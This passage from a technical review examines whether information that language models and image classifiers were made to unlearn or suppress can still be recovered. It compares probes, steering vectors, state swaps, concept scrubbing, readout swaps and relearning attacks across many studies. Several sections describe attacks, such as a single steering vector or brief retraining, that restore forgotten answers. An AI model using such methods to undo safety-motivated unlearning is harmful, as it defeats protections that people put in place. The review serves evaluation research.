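Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. Their probe identified the forgotten class 98.20% of the time in the original network and 45.14% in a retrained one. Several methods cut output accuracy to zero but left the probe's accuracy far above the retrained network's, including Amnesiac (74.68%) and POUR-P (83.38%). SCRUB brought it close to the retrained network's, at 46.02%, while the probe's accuracy on the other classes remained at 98.08%.

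This probe could identify the class no better after SCRUB than in a network that had never seen it, which is about the best result an unlearning method could have on this test. UNSIR came fairly close, at 54.18%, but it had badly damaged the network, and the probe identified the other classes only 23.91% of the time.

Probes scored 77% on the retrained networks in one paper and 45% in the other, although both papers used the same data set and design. The papers trained their probes differently, and Yong and colleagues started their networks from weights that had already learned CIFAR-100. So there is no standard score for "never seen", and each study has to measure its own with the same probe it uses on the unlearned network. SCRUB does not always succeed. When Gao and colleagues used it to forget three CIFAR-10 classes instead of one, the probe scored 78.23%, compared with 67.33% for retraining.

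Yong and colleagues dispute that SCRUB matched retraining. They trained ten networks without the forgotten class and measured how much the networks differed from one another. One measure, CKA, compares which pairs of images two networks treat as similar. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.777 and 0.836, while SCRUB scored 0.517 against them. SCRUB fell outside the normal range on all six of the paper's measures.

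This is good evidence that SCRUB did not reproduce retraining, but weak evidence that it left the class in the hidden states, because any other disturbance of the features would also lower CKA. This report counts the class as recoverable if a reader can get it back, and the only reader the study tested for this did no better on the SCRUB network than on a retrained one.

### A never-trained control for language models

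Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, made this comparison in a small language model. They trained the model to recall nine secrets, then trained it to imitate a teacher that had never memorised them. Its probability of giving a secret fell from near certainty to about 0.00003, with hardly any loss on other text. A probe for memorised text still scored 0.922 on this model, compared with at most 0.661 on the teacher.

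The lead over the teacher is hard to explain unless some trace of the memorised passages remains. But the probe only distinguishes memorised passages from similar ones that the model did not memorise. It can detect past memorisation without recovering any of the text, so its success doesn't show that the passages can still be read out of the model.

The probes have to work on passages they were not trained on. In their tests on pretrained models, Rupa and Andy paired each memorised text, such as the opening of a software licence, with a paraphrase that the model could not recite. They trained a linear probe on all the pairs but one and tested it on the pair left out. Because the original and its paraphrase also differ in wording, they ran the same procedure on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases and subtracted that score from the first. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters,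 the difference averaged 0.323 across layers.

Even after this subtraction, some of the difference doesn't come from memorisation. The same network with random weights, which had never learned any text, showed a difference of 0.188. Its signal was strongest in the first layer and gone by the last, while the trained model's signal peaked at 0.643 in the fourth. The middle layers are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than the average across layers.

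Rupa and Andy report that four published unlearning methods left the signal in place in the 70-million-parameter model. At the last layer, the probe scored 0.929 (13 of 14 passages) before unlearning and 0.857 to 0.929 (12 or 13 of 14) afterwards, a difference of at most one passage. The small model with nine secrets supports their conclusion better, because it comes with a teacher model that never learned the secrets.

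They also found that a very low probe score can be mistaken for erasure. A score well below chance is evidence that the information is present. One of their models scored 0.000 at the last layer, which means the probe separated the two classes perfectly but had the labels reversed. Swapping the labels gives a score of 1.000.

### Training against the probe

PARS, the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, adds the probes to the unlearning objective. The model minimises

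L_f + αL_r − βL_p

where L_f is low when the model avoids the unwanted answers and L_r is low when it still performs well on everything else. L_p is the average loss of the best probes at four chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, the model does better when even the best probe does badly. The constants α and β set the balance.

The results are modest. On TOFU, the output score for forgotten answers was 13.0, compared with 26.7 for the original model and 15.6 for the next best method. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original. They claim in the introduction that their method achieves perfect forgetting on TOFU and reduces leakage over 64 samples by 82.7%, but their table supports neither.

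In the stag-party example, PARS defeated the probe at layer 28, one of the four layers it had trained against. A fairer test would use a different kind of probe. Rupa and Andy ran such a test on their own method, which makes memorised and control texts look alike along the single direction that a probe reads at the last token. A new linear probe that averaged the states over all tokens scored between 0.914 and 0.955 in the middle layers. When they extended the training to these averages, the linear probe's score fell to 0.548 at the third layer, but the best nonlinear probe still reached 0.789.

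Training against probes can also make a model unlike one that never saw the data. PARS scored −104.6 on a test of whether a model has seen a text before, while the original and the other unlearned models scored between −1.8 and −6.3. The test measures how improbable the text's least expected tokens are to the model. A model that had never seen these authors' biographies would not be expected to assign them such low probabilities, so the score suggests that someone tampered with this material. Gao and colleagues' remedy, which ties each row of the readout to the average features of its class, brought one method's probe score on CIFAR-10 down to 31%, far below the 77% for a network that had never seen the class. They count this as an improvement on retraining, which is fair if the aim is to make the class unreadable, but not if the aim is to match a network that never saw it.

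### Telling a model not to mention something

An instruction to avoid a subject can change a model's hidden states but not its weights. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by an instruction to include white bears, an instruction not to mention them, or no further instruction. They tested 17 concepts in 136 contexts. For each concept, they trained linear probes to distinguish sentences that evoke it from similar sentences that don't.

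The table gives the average probability that the probes assigned to the concept, from the states at the tokens associated with it.

| Layer | No instruction | "Include" | "Do not mention" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.895 | 0.829 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.870 | 0.846 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that forbidden concepts remain highly recoverable while the model avoids them. The first row suggests a simpler explanation. At layer 0, the model has not yet processed the prompt, so each state holds only its own token. The probe gives the same score for both instructions because both contain the words "white bear". The high scores in later layers may reflect little more than the name's presence in the prompt.

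To address this objection, they also told the model not to mention "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The average probe score for the concept, across layers and all tokens, was 0.553, compared with 0.138 without an instruction and 0.772 with the instruction to include it. This rules out the name as the only cause. But a reader can still identify the animal from the description, so the prompt remains the obvious source of the signal.

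It is also doubtful that the white bear was an alternative before the instruction. Without any instruction, the model named the concept in only 10% of its answers, so in most cases the instruction introduced something the model would not have said. The paper reports no mentions under the instruction not to mention the concept, but it excludes answers that broke the instruction, and 375 of 408 remain. If the other 33 all broke it, the true rate was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% without an instruction.

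The answers provide little evidence that the forbidden concept influenced them. They were slightly more similar in meaning to the concept after "do not mention" than after no instruction, by 0.012, but they were more similar still when the instruction forbade something unrelated, such as flowers. Ramnauth and Scassellati report the unrelated prohibition for outputs and attention but not for the probes, so the probe results don't show whether forbidding any subject would raise the score.

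A better control would name the concept without asking for anything. Two prompts of the same length could say "Do not mention the white bear" and "I wrote about the white bear". The experimenter would make the model write the same answer after both prompts and probe its states at the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. If the two scores matched, the name alone would explain the concept's presence. A higher score after the prohibition would mean that forbidding the concept had made it more active, and a lower score would mean that the instruction had weakened it.

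Lindsey (2025) came close to this design with Claude models. He asked the model to copy an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a certain word. Both versions of the prompt contained the word, and he measured only during the copied sentence, so neither the mention of the word nor the output can explain a difference between them. For each word, he took the model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, subtracted the average for other words, and measured how closely the hidden states during copying aligned with the result.

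The signal for the word was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about". A later replication found the same in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. After "don't think about", the signal was close to that of unrelated words, though often slightly above it. So naming a word in the prompt doesn't necessarily produce a strong signal in the states that follow, at least when the signal is measured along a single direction. A trained probe might detect more.

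In the two largest Qwen models of the replication, the word's signal after "think about" rose in the middle layers and fell back to the level of unrelated words by the last layer. The models copied the sentence without writing the word. The word was recoverable at the middle layers but the models did not select it, which fits the definition of suppression, except that the word was never a plausible continuation of the sentence.

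## Interventions on hidden states

Measuring a word's signal in the middle layers of the Qwen models doesn't show whether the later layers used it. To find out, an experimenter has to change the hidden states partway through a run and see how the output changes.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose a middle-layer state in the running example has only two coordinates. The second is 2 when the unchosen path is "1 17 13 2" and −2 when it is "1 13 17 2". Let v be the direction of that coordinate, with length 1. Before the next layer runs, an experimenter can change the state h in three ways:

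- Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along v, so h′ = h − (h·v)v. The second coordinate becomes 0 for both graphs.
- Addition moves the state along v, so h′ = h + av. With a = −4, the second coordinate changes from 2 to −2, its value in the other graph.
- Swapping overwrites h with the state from the same place in another run, here a run on the other graph.

The remaining layers then run as usual. In this example, the model writes 11 for both graphs, so the experimenter can't rely on the emitted token and has to measure something that depends on the alternative, such as the model's scores for 13 and 17 or its reply when asked for another path.

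If removal changes those scores more than an equally large random edit does, the model was probably using the information along v, which a probe alone cannot show. If addition reverses the order of 13 and 17, the later layers respond to v, although the unmodified model may never have relied on it. A swap doesn't require a known direction, so it can transfer information that no probe has found, but it also transfers everything else that differs between the two runs.

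Addition and swapping both insert something new into the run. If the model then produces the alternative, the intervention may have revealed information the model already held, or it may have supplied that information. One test is whether someone who saw only the inserted vector, and knew how the experimenter had made it, could name the alternative. Anyone who knows the coding could name it from −4v. If the inserted vector doesn't identify the alternative, the model must have got it from its own states, its weights or the prompt.

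### Steering towards the true answer or the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried both kinds of vector on the same errors, in which a Pythia model named the wrong task for an entity in its prompt. They built one vector from the weights of a probe, so that it pointed from the task the model had named towards a target task. They added this vector to the hidden state at the layer where they had applied the probe. Its length was half that of the hidden state.

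The target was either the correct task from the answer key or the task the probe decoded from the state. The control was a random vector of the same norm. The table shows how many errors each version repaired.

| Model and training step | Errors | True target | Probe's target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
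| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

Steering towards the true target supplies the answer, so it could repair an error even if the model had never looked up the right task, as long as the later layers turn that direction into the right token. The 239 repairs at step 8,000 show that steering at this site can correct the output, but not that the state held the answer. They are still useful as a positive control. At step 1,000, even steering towards the true target repaired only 9 of the smaller model's 324 errors, so the probe target's failure at that step is very weak evidence about what the state contained.

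When the probe's prediction sets the target, the experimenter doesn't use the correct answers. The probe can't have memorised them either, because each prompt pairs entities with tasks anew. The 174 repairs at the last checkpoint therefore relied on information in the hidden state.

Some of these repairs could be luck, because the vector also points away from an answer known to be wrong. Suppose each prompt listed six tasks and the model's wrong answer was always one of them. A random pick from the other five would be right 20% of the time. Since steering towards the true target worked on 89% of the late errors, random picks would repair about 18% of them, whereas the probe's target repaired 64%. At step 8,000, by the same calculation, random picks would repair 16%, and the probe's target repaired 19%, so those 56 repairs are weak evidence that the state held the answer.

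The counts also put an upper limit on how often the probe was right. When it named the correct task, the two interventions were identical and so had the same result. The 67 extra repairs from using the true target at the last checkpoint must therefore all be of errors on which the probe was wrong, so the probe was right on at most 204 of the 271 errors. At step 8,000, it was right on at most 115 of 298.

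Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the totals do not explain why repair with the probe's target improved during training. The probe may have picked better targets, or the later layers may have become more responsive. In the larger model, repairs with the true target also rose sharply between steps 8,000 and 143,000, so more responsive later layers could explain part of the improvement. Recording the target and outcome for each prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

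A count of repairs also leaves out the correct answers that steering breaks. At the smaller model's last checkpoint, steering with the probe's target repaired 174 errors and raised accuracy over all 400 prompts from 0.323 to 0.753, which implies that it broke only about two correct answers. At step 8,000, it repaired 56 errors, but accuracy fell from 0.255 to 0.238, which implies that it broke about 63 correct answers.

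For many late errors, the right task could be recovered from the hidden state, but the model did not select it. When the experimenters strengthened that task's signal, the later layers produced it. This fits the definition of suppression, but it does not explain the original errors, because the unmodified model may not use the probe's direction.

Steering towards a deliberately wrong target is a stricter control than steering in a random direction. On synthetic tasks, steering towards wrong targets did harm in all 18 runs. On real Python programs, where the target was a variable's final value, it repaired errors in every model tested. In the model with the cleanest results, the repair rate was 0.49 for the decoded value and 0.33 for the wrong one. Much of the repair on real programs may not have depended on the value the probe read.

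### One vector for all the forgotten answers

The text of those prompts also contained the answers. Steering after unlearning is a harder test, because the prompt contains only the question. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, into four more languages. They taught the authors' biographies to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, then made the models unlearn two of the authors (1%). Their main method trained the models to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the true answers.

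A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. When Qwen had both learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on the forgotten authors fell an average of 90 points from 93.

To build the steering vector, Xiang and colleagues copied the model from before unlearning and made the copy unlearn a different set of authors. They gave the original and the copy the same questions about those authors and took the difference between their hidden states at each layer. This difference should represent how unlearning changes a hidden state in general. They then subtracted it from the hidden states of the model under test, over three consecutive layers, while that model answered questions about the two forgotten authors.

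In Qwen, subtracting the vector in the middle and later layers restored over half of the lost score in English. In Gemma, it recovered about 90% of the unlearned knowledge. Random vectors of the same length gave much smaller and less consistent gains. The vector was made from questions about other people, so it doesn't contain facts such as where a forgotten author was born. Unless the model guessed these facts, they must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

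The main gap in this argument is that it doesn't account for guessing. Subtracting a direction that leads to "I don't know" may turn refusals into guesses, and some guesses about an author's language or genre will be right. Researchers could measure how many by applying the same vector to a model that had never learned about the two authors. Guesses seem unlikely to restore half the score on invented biographies, but without this control their share is unknown.

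Xiang and colleagues also chose the steering strength and the number of layers by testing on the forgotten questions, to estimate the most an attacker could recover. A few settings can't encode the answers to 40 questions, but choosing the best ones gives a higher recovery rate than fixing them in advance would.

Some answers also stayed in place after gradient ascent and NPO, which push down the probability of the true answers without training the model to refuse. This is more surprising than the same result from a method that teaches a model to say "I don't know". The vector, made from English questions alone, also restored some answers in the other four languages, so it probably wasn't just promoting particular English words.

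The half of Qwen's lost score that steering did not recover is not evidence of erasure, because steering used a single fixed vector and the facts it missed may need a different correction. The successes are also limited to a small set of facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

### Two readings of a sentence

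In a temporarily ambiguous sentence, the alternative is a second reading of the same words. Aina and Linzen could not tell from their samples whether GPT-2 represented both readings of "Even though the band left the party", including the rare one in which "the party" is the subject of the next clause. Two studies of small, older models addressed this question by intervening on the models' hidden states.

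In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained probes on GPT-2 and the larger GPT2-XL to predict the steps of a parser that keeps a stack of partly built phrases. At each step, the parser either links the top two items, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. The readings of the sentence about the band diverge at the step where the parser either links "party" to "left" as the verb's object or does not.

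They then edited the hidden states to make the probe more confident in a chosen parse, by repeating the update

h ← h + ε ∇_h P(a | h)

where a is the desired sequence of parser steps and ε is a small step size. The gradient ∇_h P gives the change to h that raises the probe's probability for a the fastest.

Editing towards either reading made its continuations more likely, such as "went on" for the rarer one. The largest effect was at layer 2 of the small GPT-2, where the matching continuation became about eight times as likely. Eisape and colleagues also give this rise as 3 nats, which would be a factor of about 20, so they probably meant bits. They note that the effects are small in absolute terms. The effects on continuations that fit both readings or neither were harder to interpret.

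In this intervention, the experimenters chose the parse and used the gradient to write it into the hidden state. The result shows that GPT-2's later layers respond to the features the probe detects, but it doesn't show that the state contained the rarer reading before the edit.

Edits made with two other probe designs did not change GPT-2's predictions in the expected way. One of those probes had predicted the parser's steps more accurately than the probe whose edits worked. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the directions the probe identifies.

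Evidence that a model holds both readings has to come from unedited states. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Most of their results come from Pythia-70m. In one example, a comma following "After the politician signed the bill" suggests that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Some features that affected the model's choice between these continuations respond to objects, and others respond to subjects or to the ends of clauses.

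On ambiguous openings, more than half of the features for each reading were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. No one had supplied the less likely reading, and these features are inactive on most text, so their activity here is fairly good evidence that the model represents both readings before it selects a continuation.

Hanna and Mueller then tested whether the features affect which reading the model prefers. At the last noun, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0, and they changed the clause-end features to match. This reversed the model's preference for the usual reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

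The experiment turned off the object features and also raised the subject features to 2.0, about five to seven times the average activation, so the second change again supplied the subject reading. Turning off only the object features would have revealed more, because any shift towards "was" would then have depended on what the model already held.

The features also only partly explain the models' behaviour. Hanna and Mueller measured how well the features reproduced the full model's preference, on a scale where 1 is a match, and got 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other. The set was therefore missing many features that affect the choice.

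They also tested the larger Gemma-2-2b after the ambiguity was resolved, giving it complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asking whether the boy had fed the chicken. It answered 83% correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. The features behind these answers barely overlapped with those that had affected its choice of reading, with shared features making up at most 0.2% of the two sets combined. Changing the earlier features had little effect on accuracy. Gemma apparently answered without relying much on a retained trace of either reading. Many of the features it used simply favoured "Yes" or "No".

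### Swaps and what they carry over

A swap can raise an alternative's score by damaging whatever had favoured the model's choice, without revealing or supplying the alternative. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives an example. Its prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For a short period early in training, Pythia models score "John" higher than "Mary".

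They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. At the worst checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model, this difference averaged −0.753. They then overwrote the states at the second "John", in a band of middle layers, with states from a prompt that had "Alice" in that position. The difference rose to +0.200, but random vectors of the same length raised it almost as much, to +0.167, so the rise is weak evidence that the swap released a suppressed "Mary".

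The random vectors contained no names, so the swap must have worked mainly by destroying the state at the second "John". At the end of training, the same two replacements cut a strong preference for the correct name from 3.790 to −0.333 and −0.336. This makes sense if the model uses the second "John" to identify the repeated name. Without that state, the model has little information favoring either name, so the difference ends up near zero at both checkpoints.

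Dahiya and Blondin used two further tests to avoid this problem. In the first, they selected attention heads that seemed to favour the repeated name and replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated. Averaging over many names avoids inserting a particular rival. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in the same model. In the second, they checked whether the correct name gained on an unrelated name absent from the prompt, so that a fall in the score for "John" alone would not count as a gain for "Mary". The correct name clearly gained in two of the four models tested.

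The other test replaced only the information that the selected heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, using information from a second prompt with the other name in that position. The heads then gave more support to the substituted name. Damage alone cannot explain this effect, because the support shifted toward the name in the second prompt.

*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swapped hidden states between two prompts for the same multiple-choice question. One prompt asks for the correct option and the other asks for the incorrect ones. Both end with an extra, untrained token at the same position. The researchers replaced the whole hidden state at that token with the one from the other prompt, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B.

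The swap could test what a model knows about options it has rejected, since the model has to identify those options under the "eliminate" prompt. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap for each prompt. Overlap is the number of questions the model answers correctly under both prompts, as a percentage of those it answers correctly under at least one.

| Model and test | "Pick the right option" | "Eliminate the wrong ones" | Overlap |
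|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU subset | 65.5 to 66.5 | 65.4 to 66.3 | 75.5 to 76.6 |
| Qwen, Chinese medical exam | 77.1 to 80.3 | 74.4 to 77.5 | 78.1 to 81.6 |
| GLM, MMLU subset | 66.5 to 69.2 | 68.7 to 72.4 | 73.0 to 78.2 |
| GLM, Chinese medical exam | 75.9 to 76.8 | 73.5 to 77.9 | 78.7 to 82.5 |

All the changes are in the same direction, but most are small, and the scoring may account for some of them. For each result, Gao, Liu and colleagues ran two wordings of the prompt and counted a question as correct only if both gave the right answer. A swap that made the two wordings agree more often could raise this score without making either wording more accurate.

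Inserting zeros or random vectors changed the models' responses much more than inserting the other prompt's state did. The same swap at the last ordinary token of the prompt had hardly any effect. The models' responses may therefore depend mostly on the extra token's state being roughly normal, and only modestly on its exact content.

The swap added information to the receiving run. The inserted state came from another run on the same question, which may have computed which options were wrong. The experimenters did not consult an answer key, so the information still came from the model, but it may not have been present in the receiving run. If the run with the "pick" prompt had never evaluated option B, a state from the "eliminate" run could have added that evaluation.

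Accuracy rose on both prompts in all four comparisons, which a complete transfer of the answer can't explain. With a complete transfer, the two runs would swap answers, so each prompt would end up with the other's original accuracy and the overlap would stay the same. Each run may instead have combined its own cached states with the other run's conclusion, and pooling two attempts can improve accuracy.

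A better test of transfer would use only questions on which the two prompts originally gave different answers, and count how often the swap changed the recipient's answer to the donor's. It would also include, as a control, a donor state from the same kind of prompt but a different question. If that state had the same effect, the swap would be transferring the style of the task rather than information about the options.

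### When removal changes nothing

Removing information does not give the model an answer, so it avoids many of these problems. But if the output does not change, the model may not use the removed information, or it may have used a copy that the removal missed.

Amnesic probing is a standard way to run such tests. It removes a property from the hidden states at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. *LEACE* (2023) credits the idea to Elazar and colleagues, who used a removal method called INLP. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats until new classifiers predict the property poorly.

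*LEACE* does the removal in one calculation. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every class. For a state x with overall average m, the edited state is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

The edit subtracts the average, and W rescales the result so that it varies equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the class, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting that part from x makes the class averages equal. Among edits of this linear form that equalise the averages, this one moves the states the least in mean squared distance.

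The guarantee covers only linear readers. In an earlier example, the state R is 0 when B = 0 and equally likely to be −2 or 2 when B = 1. R averages 0 in both cases, so *LEACE* would leave it unchanged. But squaring R reveals B, and a transformer's layers are nonlinear, so the model could still use B after a removal that fully meets the guarantee.

The paper tested both methods on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, by removing information about parts of speech such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's result at layer 6 therefore probably reflects the loss of other information in those 360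 dimensions.

Earlier work had found that linear probes predict parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers. Yet removing part-of-speech information from those layers with the smaller edit had little effect. BERT may not need the information there, or its later layers may have rebuilt it from nonlinear traces or other clues about the words.

Training a new probe on later layers after the removal could help distinguish these explanations. If the probe can recover the property, some other source of the information survived. If neither linear nor nonlinear probes can recover it and the output is unchanged, the more likely explanation is that the model does not use the property.

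In the running example, removing the unchosen path from the state at the last position almost certainly leaves another source of that information, because the next layer can still attend to the untouched cached states over the edge list. An unchanged output would then be very weak evidence about whether the model uses the path. To test that, the experimenter would have to remove the information at every position that carries it, and at the later layers too.

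*LEACE* makes it practical to remove a concept at every layer, using a procedure called concept scrubbing. The procedure fits the edit for the first layer, applies it, runs the edited states through that layer, and fits the next edit to the result. Fitting all the edits to the original model would not work as well, because each edit changes the states that later layers receive.

The table shows how scrubbing parts of speech from language models affects their next-token prediction loss, in bits per byte of text (lower is better). SAL is an older method that also blocks linear classifiers but makes larger changes to the states. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

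| Model | No removal | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions has little effect, so the models appear to rely heavily on parts of speech. Using SAL alone would have more than doubled the estimate of this reliance for LLaMA 7B, because SAL also damages other useful information.

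In Pythia 6.9B, even the gentler method leaves the model worse at predicting tokens than a table of token frequencies. Removing information about parts of speech should not remove information about which tokens are common, so the edits probably damaged something else as well.

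## Changed weights and systems whose losses are known

The interventions on hidden states did not change the model's weights. A readout swap keeps the last hidden state, R, but replaces the readout with one from another point in the same model's training. If the model's own readout scores a wrong answer above the right one and the new readout reverses that order, R already contained the information needed to choose between them.

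He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, made such swaps in Pythia models. Let R_t be the last hidden state at training step t, after normalisation, and W_s the readout at step s. The swapped logits are:

L(t, s) = W_s R_t

In ordinary inference, s = t. To compare a correct token with one wrong rival, He and colleagues take the difference between their logits, where w_s(x) is the row of W_s for token x:

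m(t, s) = R_t · [w_s(correct) − w_s(wrong)]

At training step 1,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scores "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state reverses that order. Over 320 prompts of this kind, the step-1,000 readout scored the correct verb higher 80.0% of the time, and the final readout did so 92.5% of the time.

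The hidden state must have carried the number of the subject. The final readout is one fixed matrix, and half the prompts need "is" while the other half need "are", so a readout that ignored the state would score 50%. For the repaired prompts, a different readout was enough to correct the choice, which fits suppression at R. This doesn't show that the step-1,000 readout destroyed the information, since the full set of logits may still determine R.

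A failed swap is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 56.6%. The rotation has to fit the whole vocabulary, so it can easily misplace the direction that separates "is" from "are". Earlier in training, swaps failed even where a linear probe succeeded, as the table shows (guessing scores 0.50).

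| Model and type of prompt | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

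A readout can compare the two verbs only along the difference between their rows, whereas the probe can learn any direction. At step 512, the state separated singular from plural subjects along a direction that none of the tested readouts used well.

In the last row, the gap between probe and readout never closed. At the end of training, the probe was still right on nearly every prompt, but the readout ranked the wrong verb higher on 21% of them. The model might not write either verb, though. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the correct verb was more likely than the wrong one on 75% of these prompts but was never the most likely token in the vocabulary.

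Some gaps between probe and readout don't show that the model had the answer. For questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the probe scored 1.00 on the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model and the readout scored 0.63. But the probe also scored 0.86 on the untrained model, probably because it learned a value for each number from the number's token. He and colleagues therefore don't claim that the model encodes the comparison.

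They also tested whether slow learning in the readout causes the early lag by training small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, the step-512 readout, applied to the step-256 hidden states, predicted text 0.91 nats per token better than the step-256 readout did. At four times the normal rate, each checkpoint's own readout worked best. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so a model whose outputs lag behind its hidden states for longer can still end up about as good.

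### Training the answers back

A readout swap tests only the last step of the computation, but unlearning can change every layer. A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the lost answers return. If the weights still hold the answers, a small change to the weights may be enough to bring them back.

The extra training may itself teach the answers again. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some tests add substantial new information to the model, and recommended that a test add as little as possible. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) had already required that the training text give no direct information about the test questions.

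Fast relearning alone doesn't show whether a model lost an answer or only stopped selecting it. A model may recover the answer in ten steps because a trace of it survived, or because any model with the same general knowledge could learn it that quickly. The number of steps is informative only when compared with the number for a model that never had the knowledge. Probing after unlearning needs the same control.

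*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes image classifiers trained from scratch without one class of images. Before relearning, they never gave that class as an answer. One relearning method raised their accuracy on the missing class to between 19.6% and 89.4% on the CIFAR-10 data set. On TinyImageNet, it raised their accuracy to between 72% and 100%, close to the ordinary network's 78% to 100%. Without this comparison, similar recovery in an unlearned network might be mistaken for evidence that it had kept the class.

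*UNO* (2025) made the comparison for image generators. It gave 50 training updates to unlearned models and to a model retrained without the forgotten class, then measured how much the share of generated images from that class rose. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the share rose more in every unlearned model than in the retrained one, which suggests that traces of the class remained. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it rose less in every unlearned model. Unlearning had apparently made those digits harder to learn than for a model that had never seen them, so slow relearning does not prove erasure.

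Comparing a language model with one never trained on the unwanted data usually requires training a model from scratch, which is practical only at a small scale. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this with models of Korean and English text and of arithmetic. It compares relearning in a suppressed model, a model trained without the unwanted data, and a student that starts from random weights and learns to imitate the suppressed model. Because the student doesn't inherit the suppressed model's weights, it can learn from that model only what its outputs reveal.

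### Training on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a way to train a model for longer without teaching it the tested answers. The method starts with a set of independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest, and splits them at random into two parts, T and V. The model unlearns both parts. An attacker then trains it on T and tests it on V. If unlearning only taught the model to avoid such facts, training on T may undo the avoidance for V as well.

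Their definition of removal resembles the matched pair. Let Y be the answer to a question that no one could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, if the model had been trained on data from a world where the other answer was true, the unlearned weights would have had the same distribution. High accuracy on V shows that the weights still carry information about the answers, but low accuracy doesn't show that the information is gone, because this attack may have failed to extract it.

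Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts were in plain text for unlearning and in multiple-choice questions for the attack. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on other text; RMU, which disturbs the hidden states; and training on random wrong answers. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training.

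The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, was at least 88% with every method that left other abilities nearly intact. For invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, the rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with random wrong answers, but still high with RMU.

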